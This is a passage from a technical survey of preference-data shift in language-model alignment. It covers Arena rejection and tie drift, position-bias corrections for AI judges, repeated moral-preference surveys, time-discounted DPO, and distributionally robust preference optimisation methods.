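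To keep the figure at 75%, weak pairs would have to grow from 50% to 54.2% of all the pairs shown. In a disease outbreak, a change like this happens by itself, because more sick people means more people with symptoms. But Arena draws the two models before anyone votes, so harsher voters don't cause it to draw weaker models. The input causes the label, so strictly speaking the change is concept shift, whatever happens to the odds. This argument applies better to the models in a pair than to the whole input, because visitors choose their own prompts.

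The distinction matters when estimating the new label frequencies without new labels. A standard method averages a model's predictions on new inputs to estimate how common each label is, adjusts the predictions with the formula above, and repeats until the estimate settles. Alexandari and colleagues prove that this method returns the old frequencies if the inputs come from the same distribution as before and the method starts from the model's own average predictions. If the mix of pairs on Arena stayed the same, the method would therefore show no change in label frequencies, no matter how much more often voters rejected both answers.

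Harsher voters cause a small covariate shift even in a dataset that discards the rejections. In the example, strong pairs make up 56% of the votes with a winner at first and 60% after the odds double.

### Testing for a constant change in the odds

The formula can still usefully correct for concept shift if voters' odds of rejection rise by the same factor for every input. The published Arena results allow two rough checks of this condition.

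If the odds of rejecting both answers grow by the same factor in every group, the rejection rate should rise by the most percentage points in the groups where it is closest to 50%. The predictions below apply the overall growth in the odds, about 13% a month, to each group's average rejection rate.

| Group of pairs | Average rejections | Predicted monthly rise | Observed monthly rise |
|---|---|---|---|
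| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | 13.0% | 1.36 points | 1.41 points |
| Models with open weights | 23.2% | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Strongest third of pairs | 14.5% | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Middle third | 16.3% | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Weakest third | 20.4% | 1.96 | 1.63 |

The first two groups fit well. Among the thirds, the one with the weakest pairs should have changed most but changed least, although this could be due to chance because the standard errors are about 0.2 points.

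The other check concerns ties. A constant factor should reduce ties and wins in the same proportion, so ties should have fallen by about 0.45 points a month in 2024. Instead, they rose by an estimated 0.05 points a month, with a standard error of 0.29. This is some evidence against a constant factor, but it doesn't rule one out.

In a better test, comparable raters would judge the same saved prompts and answers at two dates, choosing from the same four options. If the shift has the constant form, the log-odds of rejection should rise by the same amount for every pair of answers, and the relative odds of A, B and a tie should not change. With 200 votes per pair at each date, the estimated rise for one pair would have a standard error of about 0.23, compared with a true rise of 0.69 if the odds doubled. Chen and colleagues suggest also asking raters for two separate judgments on each comparison,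 a forced choice and a verdict on whether each answer is acceptable.

They tested another correction, using new votes about old models. For each of 18 frequently judged models, they estimated the monthly change in the rejection rate from pairs without that model, then subtracted this change from the votes on the model's own pairs. The average trend fell from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month. The drift was therefore mostly shared across the models, and a developer could measure it on a small reference set. Subtracting percentage points and rescaling odds give similar results near the average rejection rate but not at the extremes. For example, doubling the odds adds less than five points to a rate of 5% but 17 points to a rate of 40%.

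Whether to correct the drift depends on what the labels are for. If people now need better answers, the older labels are out of date.

### How forced choices and scoring rules hide changes in ties

The same arithmetic applies to ties. Suppose 60% of raters choose a, 20% choose b and 20% call a tie. If the odds of a tie double, the shares become 50%, 16.7% and 33.3%, and a still gets 75% of the votes that pick a winner.

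Now suppose raters must choose, and those who see no difference pick at random. The share for a falls from 70% to 66.7%, and its lead in a Bradley-Terry model falls from 0.85 to 0.69. Raters have only become more likely to see the two responses as equal, but the drop makes it look as if they like response a less than before. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also assumes that raters split ties at random, and concludes that a reward model trained on such data misjudges the strength of preferences.

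Forced choices also don't show how often raters would have called a tie. If raters split ties at random, a 70% share for a is compatible with any tie rate from zero to 60%. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves this for forced choices in general. In its simulation, a statistical model learned the tie rate when raters could call ties, but when they could not, its estimate was still about ten points too low after 1,000 comparisons.

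A dataset that records ties still needs a rule for scoring them. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) compares three scoring methods on Arena data. Lee's margin is the distance between a model's win rate and 50%, reported here for a pair of models more closely matched than about 90% of the other pairs. The table also applies each method to the example.

| Treatment of ties | Share for a with 20% ties | Share for a with 33% ties | Lee's margin | Judgments needed |
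|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 75% | 75% | 13.3 points | 186 |
| Half a vote to each side | 70% | 66.7% | 10.5 points | 300 |
| Count them against one model | 60% | 50% | 9.3 points | 385 |

The last column gives the number of judgments needed for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. This number is proportional to the inverse square of the margin, so a modest change in scoring can double it.

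Dropping ties is the only option that gives the same result after the odds of a tie double. It is also the most optimistic option, because ties are concentrated in the closest pairs. In Lee's data, the median tie rate was 11.4% across well-sampled pairs, but 21.1% across those in which neither model won more than 60% of the votes that had a winner.

Counting a "both are bad" vote as half a vote for each side has a similar effect. In the earlier example, A's score would fall from 60% to 58.3% because voters had become harsher, even though they still preferred A to B at the same odds. Chen and colleagues used half votes in their main ratings of model strength, but the ratings hardly changed when they dropped these votes.

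### Position bias as a label-frequency correction

Because the responses appear in random order, the correct frequencies of the labels "first response" and "second response" are known to be one half, which is a useful benchmark that ties and rejections lack.

Showing a judge the same pair in both orders separates its preference from its position bias. Let ℓ₁ be the log-odds that it prefers a when a comes first, and ℓ₂ the log-odds that it prefers a when a comes second. If position adds a constant to the log-odds,

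preference = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) / 2

position bias = (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂) / 2

Suppose an AI judge chooses response A 80% of the time when A comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0, so the preference for A and the bias toward the first response are both 0.69. Without the bias, the judge would choose A 67% of the time. Coming first doubles a response's odds of being chosen. Zhang and colleagues point out that no one could tell a strong preference from a weaker one plus a bias using only the results with A first.

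Liusie and colleagues' correction multiplies the odds of the first response by a constant α, which is the label-reweighting formula with two labels. With α = 0.5, the judge's 80% for response a becomes 67%, and a also gets 67% when it comes second. An equivalent rule is to choose the first response only when the judge's probability for it exceeds 67%.

The weights from the formula don't fully correct position bias, however, because it is not prior probability shift. The judge picks the first response 65% of the time across both orders. Weights of 0.50 / 0.65 for "first" and 0.50 / 0.35 for "second" imply α = 0.54, but with that value the judge still picks the first response 51.6% of the time. Liusie and colleagues avoid this remaining bias by tuning α directly, which helped their most biased judge most. On one measure of dialogue quality, that judge's rank correlation with human scores rose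 from 0.42 to 0.60, while a less biased model barely improved.

Judging every pair in both orders doubles the number of judge calls. To avoid this, *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues, 2024) estimates the bias from the average probability the judge assigns to the first position. The order must be random, because if the better response usually came first, the method would count the real quality difference as bias and remove it.

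The constant also has to fit the judge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 AI judges with the answers in both orders and found that the first position's share of wins differed from 50% by between 0.2 points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 19.2 points (Qwen 3 8B). The difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 points, so replacing one Gemini model with another could make an old correction useless.

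Some evidence suggests that position bias behaves like a constant in the log-odds. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had AI judges compare texts that people had already scored, and found that swapping the order changed the verdict mostly when the scores were close. A constant would have this effect. If being first doubles the odds of winning, a response in an evenly matched pair wins 67% of the time when it is first and 33% when it is second. A response that would win 90% of the time without the bias wins 95% when first and 82% when second, so it remains the favorite in either order. The same judge would therefore pick the first response 67% of the time on a test set of evenly matched pairs and 56% of the time on a set of these lopsided pairs.

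## Preferences that change, in a repeated survey and in simulation

Researchers can ask the same people the same survey questions again, or change the labels on a fixed set of responses in a simulation. Both methods isolate a change in P(c | z) much better than a public voting site like Arena does, because Arena's log can't show the same person judging the same two answers twice.

### A survey that repeats its questions

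In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the number of dependents, the years of life a transplant would add, the time on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Like preference data, each record contains two options and a choice between them, but the options are patients rather than responses to a prompt.

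Participants could complete up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared twice in every session, and the researchers generated nearly all the others at random. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed all the attention checks. The analysis covers the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, 132 of whom completed all five.

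The six repeated comparisons differed in difficulty. In two of them, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In another two, two features favoured each patient and four were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient. For each participant and comparison, the researchers counted how often the participant went against their own more common choice. On average, this happened between 6% and 20% of the time, and people were most consistent on the two seven-to-one comparisons.

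A smaller survey by some of the same researchers had similar results. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) held up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, which analysed responses from 52 people, participants departed from their usual choice 12% to 14% of the time on three controversial pairs of patients and at most 1% of the time on three uncontroversial pairs.

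### What repetition rules out

When the same person judges the same pair again, the input and the rater are both fixed, so only P(c | x, a, b, k) can differ.

The researchers shuffled which patient appeared on the left and the order of the listed features. A participant who favours whoever is on the left would therefore look inconsistent. But the shuffling was equally random in every session, so it could not make answers drift in one direction over time.

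The patients in the randomly generated comparisons came from the same distribution in every session, so training a model on someone's first session and testing it on their fourth involves no covariate shift. If the model's accuracy falls by more than chance would explain, the person's rule for choosing has probably changed.

Averages over the whole group need more care because people dropped out. A model from the first session can be tested on the fifth only for participants who completed all five, so a curve of the group average covers fewer people at longer gaps between sessions. Comparing each participant with their own earlier answers avoids this problem.

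### Inconsistency without change

People can be inconsistent without changing their preferences. A rater with a fixed 80% chance of choosing one response, as in the earlier example, chooses the other 20% of the time, but P(c | z) stays the same, so these random reversals are noise rather than shift. The survey's reversal rates of 6% to 20% could therefore all come from people whose preferences never changed.

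Reversals were more common in comparisons that a participant should find difficult, judging by that person's other choices. Keswani and colleagues argue from this that the reversals were more than random noise, but a Bradley-Terry model with fixed scores predicts the same pattern, because choices reverse more often when the two options are closer in score. Boerstler and colleagues also found more reversals in difficult comparisons. On controversial pairs, their participants took a median of eight seconds over their unusual answers and six over their usual ones, which suggests that these were close calls rather than careless answers. Some participants may have been indifferent between the two patients, in which case choosing each some of the time is a stable policy.

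Repeating a question within a session as well as between sessions makes it possible to separate noise from change. Let p₁ and p₂ be a person's chance of choosing A in two different sessions. Then

chance that two answers from the same session differ = 2p(1 − p), with p = p₁ or p₂

chance that two answers from different sessions differ = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)

Subtracting the average of the two within-session figures from the between-session figure leaves

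extra disagreement between sessions = (p₁ − p₂)²

If a person's chance of choosing A stays constant, their answers differ as often within a session as between sessions on average, however inconsistent the person is. If that chance falls from 90% to 60% between two sessions, answers from the same session differ 33% of the time on average and answers from different sessions differ 42% of the time. The nine-point gap is the square of the change in probability (0.3² = 0.09). The calculation assumes that people don't remember their earlier answers from the same session, because remembering them would make people look more consistent within sessions than they are.

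The kidney survey has the data to compare repeats within a session with repeats across sessions, but its stability score combines the two. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has no within-session figure to subtract, because participants judged each pair only once per session.

### Evidence of lasting change

Keswani and colleagues looked for lasting change by fitting a separate model to each participant's choices in each session. They then checked how often the models from two sessions agreed on 10,000 random comparisons, correcting for chance agreement. Agreement declined as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was only −0.12. This decline points to lasting change, because constant noise would reduce agreement equally for every pair of sessions.

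Low agreement by itself means little, because a session of 60 answers is too short to determine a person's rule. Boerstler and colleagues showed this by simulating a person who applied a fixed list of priorities without error. The table gives the average agreement between models in their larger study.

| Source of the two models | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two sessions of the simulated person | 88.6% |
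| Two sessions of the same real person | 79.6% |
| Two different real people | 73.4% |

Models from two sessions of a real person disagreed on 20.4% of comparisons, while models from two sessions of a perfectly consistent simulated person disagreed on 11.4%. Boerstler and colleagues interpret the nine-point difference as evidence that people changed how they decide. However, the simulated person never reverses an answer at random, so models of a real person with a fixed rule and some noise would also disagree on more than 11.4%. A fairer baseline would reverse the simulated answers as often as each participant reversed their own.

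Keswani and colleagues also divided their participants at the median on two measures, the consistency of their repeated answers and the agreement between their session models. This produced four groups, which seem to have changed in different ways:

| Repeated answers | Session models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
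| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, from a more complex starting point |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features, with large changes in their weights |

The third group looks like noise without drift. The fourth is harder to classify, because the change in its members' feature weights was measured by adding up the squared differences between successive sessions. That total can only grow, and it would grow even for someone with fixed weights and noisy answers. The distance between the first and last sessions' weights would be a better test, because noise alone would not make it increase with time.

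Even when change is real and lasting, an AI developer may not want to follow it. People in the first two groups simplified their rule as the survey went on. Their later answers are the better guide if they had worked out what they cared about, but they may have simplified because they were tired of comparing eight features, which would make the earlier answers better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

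Over longer periods, too, much apparent change seems to be fluctuation. *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) analysed 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour that the US General Social Survey put to the same people three times between 2006 and 2014. If people update their views and keep the new ones, their second answer should predict the third better than the first does, whereas if they fluctuate around a settled view, the first and second should predict it about equally well. The results were mixed but fitted the settled-view pattern somewhat better. People may have less settled views when judging a chatbot's answers.

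### When noise causes a shift

Randomly reversed labels weaken a reward model's predictions without changing its rankings. If 80% of raters prefer a, and 10% of all labels are reversed at random, a wins 74% of the time and its lead in reward falls from 1.39 to 1.05. The effect is the same in every batch as long as the rate stays at 10%. But if a new group of hurried raters reverses 30% of labels, a wins only 62% of the time and the lead falls to 0.49. This change in the labels is a concept shift, even though the new raters prefer a as often as the old ones did.

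Inconsistent raters may also lean in a particular direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels come from people who have no opinion on the question or who make one up on the spot. They cite Philip Converse's 1964 study of public opinion, in which people asked the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. In two datasets of ratings, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Purely random reversals would pull a large group's vote toward an even split but would not change which side was ahead. If one batch has more inconsistent annotators than the next, the difference could easily be mistaken for a change in preferences.

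### How models of early answers performed later

Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on each participant's answers from one session and tested it on that person's later sessions. The network gives each patient a score and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to predict the choice. Constant noise in the answers would make the error rate high but flat, whereas lasting change in the participant's preferences would make the error rate rise with time.

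For the group that was unstable on both measures, errors rose significantly with the number of questions since training when the network was trained on the first, third or fourth session. The rise narrowly missed significance when the network was trained on the second. In a regression on the networks trained on first-session answers, a tenfold increase in the number of questions since training added about 2.8 percentage points to this group's error rate and about 1.4 points to that of the group that was stable on both measures.

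These increases are small compared with the gap between the two groups, which was already about ten points at the start. Most of the extra error for unstable participants therefore comes from sources other than drift, such as noise or rules too complex to learn from one session. Part of the gap also results from how the researchers grouped people, since they classed participants as unstable partly because models of their choices disagreed.

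Keswani and colleagues suggest giving recent answers more weight when a change in someone's answers is legitimate, and using methods that tolerate label noise when it is not. Favouring recent answers increases the effect of noise. If someone has a fixed 80% chance of choosing A each time, the majority of nine answers is A 98% of the time, but their latest answer is A only 80% of the time.

### Discounting old labels

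One of the recency methods that Keswani and colleagues mention is non-stationary DPO, a version of direct preference optimization for preferences that drift. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, start from a Bradley-Terry model in which rewards depend on the date:

P(rater prefers a to b | x, t) = σ(r(x, a, t) − r(x, b, t))

Here t is the time step in which the rater gave the label, which could be a day, a week or a collection round. The developer wants the rewards at the current step, T, but all the labels are older. Non-stationary DPO fits one set of rewards to all of them and gives older labels less weight. It minimises the sum, over all records i, of

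−γ^(T − tᵢ − 1) log σ(r(xᵢ, chosen response) − r(xᵢ, rejected response))

The rewards are defined as in ordinary DPO, and the only new element is the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1. The newest labels, from step T − 1, have a weight of 1. With γ = 0.95, a label's weight halves about every 13.5 steps and is about 0.08 after 50 steps. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

A sliding window is a cruder alternative that counts every label from the last w steps equally and ignores the rest. The table compares the methods on labels spread evenly over 100 steps, with a sudden change in preferences partway through. It gives the share of total weight on labels made after the change.

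| First step with new preferences | Equal weights | γ = 0.95 | Window of 33 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% | 100% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% | 100% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% | 61% |

If every preference reverses at step 81, ordinary DPO learns the old preferences, because they account for 80% of the labels. With discounting, the new preferences have most of the weight, but the old labels still make the model less confident than it should be.

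The method relies on several assumptions. Every label needs a date, and the distribution of prompts and the reference model must stay the same over time. The theory also requires some labels from every step and a known upper limit on the total amount of drift:

Σ ‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖ ≤ B, summed over all steps

where θₜ stands for the parameters of the best policy at step t. The limit applies to the total, so preferences may change a little at every step or all at once. Son and colleagues then set

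γ = 1 − √(B / (dT))

where d is the number of parameters. Four times as much drift doubles 1 − γ, which makes the method forget about twice as fast.

For a simple class of policies, they prove that the loss in expected reward shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of labels and the amount of drift, B, is fixed. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many labels. Standard bounds for constant preferences shrink as n^(−1/2), so halving them takes only four times as many. Developers seldom know B in advance, so they would have to choose γ by testing it on recent labels or by guessing.

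### Tests with simulated drift

Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B with three datasets in which they controlled the drift. They measured the accuracy of the policy's implicit reward on held-out pairs labelled with the current preferences.

The first dataset uses survey questions on global issues and the share of people in each country who gave each answer. Labels for the first third of the time steps follow opinion in the United States, and labels for the last third follow opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil. In the middle third, the researchers gradually blended the two countries' answers. Non-stationary DPO was more than 60% accurate, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. This drift is more like gradually replacing unidentified raters than like raters changing their minds, but both count as concept shift.

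They also tried adding the date to the prompt and training with ordinary DPO. This could in principle turn the concept shift into a covariate shift, as recording the guideline version can, but it did no better than ordinary DPO without dates. One possible reason is that the training data contained no labels from the test date. The model also had to learn that the date should affect its judgment of the responses, whereas discounting builds in the assumption that recent labels are more relevant.

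For the second dataset, the researchers labelled prompts and responses from UltraFeedback with two existing reward models, using PairRM for labels before the change in preferences and ArmoRM for those after it. They varied the date of the change and the share of pairs that the two models labelled differently. When the change came late and reversed nearly all the preferences, non-stationary DPO was up to 20 points more accurate than the methods that ignore dates. The two approaches performed about equally well when the models labelled 70% of pairs or fewer differently, and also when preferences did not change.

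In the third dataset, the labels switched from favoring helpful responses to favoring safe ones, and many of the prompts were harmful requests. When the change was gradual, discounting improved accuracy by more than ten points. In the tests with a sudden change, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the change, using a rule that gives labels from just before the change a weight of about 1% or less. A developer who knew the date that precisely could delete the older labels instead, so these tests somewhat overstate the method's usefulness.

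They compared discounting with sliding windows only in a small synthetic experiment. The simulated preferences were constant for 33 steps, changed gradually over the next 33 and stayed constant for the last 34. A window of 33 steps worked best, since it contained only labels made under the final preferences. A window of ten steps eventually did about as well but learned more slowly, and longer windows did worse because they included conflicting labels. Discounting was less sensitive to the choice of γ, with accuracy above 80% for any value from 0.5 to 0.97.

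In the two datasets labelled by reward models, the researchers gave each pair a random date, so old and new records contained the same mix of prompts and responses. The drift is therefore a pure concept shift. The reweighting experiments by Ackermann and colleagues did the opposite, changing the responses while keeping the rater fixed. The drift is also simpler than the changes in the kidney survey, where people's rules changed by different amounts and their answers were noisy throughout.

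### Forgetting preferences that did not change

Discounting labels by date treats all old labels as equally out of date. A user who once wanted short answers and now wants long ones probably still wants them to be accurate, and old labels remain good evidence about accuracy.

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) measures how much this uniform forgetting hurts performance, using PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. The paper's system chooses one of four answers to show a user and learns only from the user's rating of that answer. After initial training, the researchers inverted the ratings of half the users, so that their favourite answers became their least favourite. The scores below are average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

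| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.542 |
| Sliding window of 200 to 1,000 interactions | 0.544–0.560 |
| Standard method without a sliding window | 0.610 |
| Selective forgetting | 0.641 |

The sliding windows barely beat random choice, partly because they were small. Even the longest held fewer interactions than there were users, so it may have contained no data on a given person. Milder uniform discounting did about as well as a version of the standard method, and stronger discounting did about six points worse than selective forgetting.

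Selective forgetting makes the system less certain only about the kinds of user and answer for which its latest prediction was unusually wrong. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy estimate that if preferences change along s of the model's d dimensions, uniform forgetting has to add roughly d/s times as much uncertainty in total to have the same effect in those s dimensions. For 5 of 128 dimensions, that is about 26 times as much. The estimate assumes that the model was initially about equally certain in every dimension.

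Their system can locate its errors because it keeps receiving ratings from identifiable users. A developer with a fixed dataset of anonymous comparisons has only their dates, and would need other evidence of which preferences had changed.

### Using the wrong correction

If only the responses have changed, old labels are as valid as new ones, and discounting them throws information away. Suppose a developer has 10,000 labels spread evenly over 100 steps and discounts them with γ = 0.95. The labels are then about as informative as 3,850 equally weighted ones, by the formula used earlier for importance weights, and standard errors are about 1.6 times larger.

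Son and colleagues found no such penalty when they tested their method on data without drift, which suggests that 10,000 labels were more than enough for that task. But their data had the same mix of prompts and responses in recent steps as in earlier ones, whereas a policy in training changes the mix. If the policy wrote short answers for the first 50 steps and long ones for the last 50, discounting would cut the short answers' share of the total weight from 50% to 7%. A reward model that couldn't fit all the data would then fit the short answers poorly, and it would be unreliable if the policy later returned to them.

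Discounting old comparisons can still help by accident when a reward model is misspecified, because recent comparisons tend to involve responses closer to those of the current policy. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, pooling two equally large batches put A 0.18 points above B. Giving the first batch a weight of 0.08 puts B 0.37 points above A, compared with 0.50 when only the later policy's pairs are used. Importance weighting by response probability favors responses typical of the current policy more directly, since it can keep an old comparison at full weight if the current policy is still likely to generate those responses.

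As shown earlier, importance weighting can't correct for a reversed preference. Suppose raters judged one pair 100 times in an old batch and 100 times in a new one, and a developer wants to know how often raters now choose option a.

| What happened | Equal weights | Old labels discounted to 0.08 | Importance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share preferring a fell from 70% to 30% | 50% | 33% | 50% |
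| Share preferring a stayed at 70% | 70% | 70%, but 200 labels are worth about 115 | 70% |

When preferences and responses change together, some pairs may have only old labels. Discounting gives those labels less weight even if they are still correct. Importance weighting may give them more weight, even if raters would now choose differently. The developer has to ask raters to judge some of the old pairs again to find out whether their choices have changed.

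## Robust training methods and the shift each one guards against

Importance weighting and discounting both correct for a shift that has already begun. Distributionally robust training is a precaution instead. The developer chooses a set U of distributions that future data might follow, called the uncertainty set, and trains the policy that does best under the worst of them:

minimise, over policies, the maximum over Q in U of (average loss under Q)

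U usually contains every distribution within some distance ρ of the training data. This distance is the radius.

### How the uncertainty set determines what training covers

Suppose 80% of the prompts in a dataset are casual questions and 20% are coding questions. Raters prefer the longer response 80% of the time for casual questions and 40% of the time for coding questions. A simple reward model scores the longer response higher by the same amount on every prompt. The longer response wins 72% of all comparisons, so ordinary training sets that amount at 0.94.

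A developer who expects more coding prompts could train for a rise in their share to as much as 50%. The worst case for this model is an even mix, in which the longer response wins 60% of the time, and robust training sets the lead at 0.41. A developer who expects raters to change their minds could instead keep the mix of prompts fixed and let the share preferring the longer response move by up to ten points on each kind of prompt. In that worst case, the longer response wins 62% of the time, and the lead is 0.49.

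The two precautions differ more when the reward model can learn a separate lead for each kind of prompt:

| Lead of the longer response | Ordinary training | Prompt mix may change | Preferences may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same lead for all prompts | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Separate lead, casual questions | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.85 |
| Separate lead, coding questions | −0.41 | −0.41 | 0 |

Once the model is correctly specified, guarding against a new mix of prompts changes nothing, but guarding against new preferences still makes the model more cautious. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of optimisation methods, makes the general point that protection depends on the choice of uncertainty set as well as on its radius.

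If coding prompts rise to 50%, the single-lead model has an average loss of 0.673 after robust training and 0.706 after ordinary training. But if they stay at 20%, robust training makes the model worse, with an average loss of 0.624 instead of 0.593.

### Which parts of a preference record may change

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, want a model that still performs well when prompts differ from those in training. Their uncertainty set is

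U = {Q : TV(Q, P_train) ≤ ρ}, where TV(Q, P) = ½ Σ |Q(z, c) − P(z, c)|

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For example, raising the share of coding prompts from 20% to 50%, with nothing else changed, gives a TV distance of 0.3. When Mandal and colleagues train a reward model, Q is a distribution over whole records, including which response won. The set therefore includes changes in responses and preferences too, although their stated aim is robustness to new prompts. In the reinforcement-learning step, the policy writes the responses and the reward model scores them, so only the prompts can vary.

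Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, are concerned with preferences that differ between regions, populations and periods. Yet their set also covers the whole record:

U = {Q : D(Q, P_train) ≤ ρ}

In one version, KLDPO, D is the KL divergence. In the other, WDPO, it is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability between records to turn one distribution into the other. The KL divergence splits into two parts:

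KL(Q ‖ P) = KL(Q(z) ‖ P(z)) + average over Q(z) of KL(Q(c | z) ‖ P(c | z))

The first part measures covariate shift and the second measures concept shift, and a single radius limits their sum. A developer concerned only about changes in preferences therefore can't prevent the worst case from being entirely a shift toward unusual prompts.

DPO-PRO, which Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) propose in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, leaves P(z) alone. For each pair it starts from q, the estimated probability that raters prefer a to b, and allows any probability p in

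U(z) = {p : (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ}

Kim and colleagues argue that developers control how they collect prompts and responses and can keep refreshing them, but that more data will not make human judgments consistent or stop them from changing over time. Developers' control over collection is a good reason to trust the inputs in a dataset, but a weaker reason to expect the same inputs in use, where users write their own prompts.

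Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, separate three levels of shift. They divide the data into groups g, such as subject categories, and let Q take the form

Q(x, a, b, c) = Σ ω_g Q_g(x) P_g(a, b | x) Q_g(c | x, a, b), summed over groups

Each level has its own limit:

- Group shift: ½ Σ |ω_g − α_g| ≤ ρ₁, where α_g is the group's share of the training data and ω_g its new share.
- Prompt shift: the Wasserstein distance between Q_g(x) and P_g(x) is at most ρ₂.
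- Preference shift: for each pair, the probability that the recorded choice reverses is at most ρ₃.

Jian and Yang keep the response factor, P_g(a, b | x), the same as in training because the pairs in an existing dataset are fixed. TPO therefore has no term for the shift caused by changes in the policy's own responses during training.

| Method | Prompts may change | Responses may change | Choices given the pair may change |
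|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues, reward model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mandal and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Yes | No | No |
| WDPO and KLDPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DPO-PRO | No | No | Yes |
| TPO, within each group | Yes | No | Yes |

Group shift in TPO can be covariate shift or concept shift, depending on whether the model's input identifies the group. The same is true of the shift caused by a new rater pool.

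### How the algorithms search for the worst case

Nobody can check every distribution in these sets, so each method uses a shortcut, and the shortcut can cover less than the set does.

Mandal and colleagues reweight the records in each training batch to make the average loss as high as the radius allows, then update the model with those weights. With a total variation radius of ρ, this moves a share ρ of the total weight from the records with the lowest loss to the record with the highest. In a batch of ten with ρ = 0.2, the two lowest-loss records fall to zero weight and the highest-loss record rises from 10% to 30%. At ρ = 1, the model trains on only the highest-loss record in each batch.

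KLDPO reweights records more smoothly, in proportion to exp(loss / τ), with a smaller τ giving stronger reweighting. At τ = 0.05, a record whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets 7.4 times as much weight.

Both algorithms can only reweight existing records, so they can't represent a kind of prompt that nobody wrote. They can represent a change in preferences only to the extent that some raters already chose the other way. Mislabelled records also tend to have a high loss, so the algorithms give them more weight.

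WDPO does not reweight anything. It adds a penalty to each record's loss,

ℓ + ρ ‖∇_z ℓ‖²

where the second term measures how quickly the loss changes when the embeddings of the text, the numbers that represent its words, move slightly. The recorded choice stays put. In practice WDPO therefore guards against small changes in wording that leave the old label correct, which is a covariate shift, even though its uncertainty set includes changes in preferences.

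TPO applies a similar perturbation to the prompt's embeddings only, and gives more weight to groups with a high loss. For preference shift, it adds a penalty to the loss of ρ₃ times the chosen response's lead whenever that lead is positive. If raters judged each pair once, ordinary DPO can always lower its loss by widening the lead. With the penalty, the loss is lowest when the lead is ln((1 − ρ₃) / ρ₃), which is 2.2 when ρ₃ is 10% and 1.4 when it is 20%.

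DPO-PRO needs no search, because the worst probability has a formula. If the model currently favours a, it is

p̂ = q − √(ρ q(1 − q))

and if the model favours b, the minus becomes a plus, with p̂ always kept between 0 and 1. The algorithm then trains on p̂ in place of q. When 80% of raters prefer a and ρ = 0.1, p̂ is 67%, and the best lead falls from 1.39 to 0.72. For any pair on which 35% to 65% prefer a, the best lead is zero.

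If each pair has a single label, q is 0 or 1 and the set contains only the recorded choice, so DPO-PRO is the same as ordinary DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing 1 with 1 − ε. Without this change, the method needs several judgments per pair, or a probability from an AI judge or reward model, to differ from ordinary DPO.

### Tests on other datasets and other objectives

Mandal and colleagues trained reward models on 400,000 records from the Unified-Feedback dataset and tested them on RewardBench. With Gemma 2B as the base model, average accuracy was 72.3% after ordinary training and 72.9% after robust training at ρ = 0.2, a difference about as large as the standard errors. Accuracy on reasoning rose from 66.8% to 71.4%, while accuracy on difficult chat prompts fell from 45.0% to 42.5%.

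This test changes the prompts, as intended, but it also changes the responses and the source of the labels, like the compound shifts that Le and colleagues studied. The test distribution may also lie outside the uncertainty set. If the training source would never have produced the test prompts, the total variation distance between the training and test prompt distributions is 1, even if the prompts look similar.

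The robust version of DPO raised accuracy from 60.9% to 64.5% at ρ = 1 on data from the same source as the training data. Protection from shift can't explain this gain, because that data did not shift. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons from another source, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 64.4% at ρ = 0.4.

Xu and colleagues tested something closer to a pure concept shift. They trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded fear in a text, then evaluated it with a reward that gave increasing weight to anger. Ordinary DPO got worse as the reward changed, whereas WDPO and KLDPO remained fairly stable. In theory, their uncertainty set covers this change in the standard of judgment. KLDPO plausibly helps because some training records favoured the angrier text, and reweighting could give those records more influence. It is less clear why WDPO's penalty on sensitivity to wording should help.

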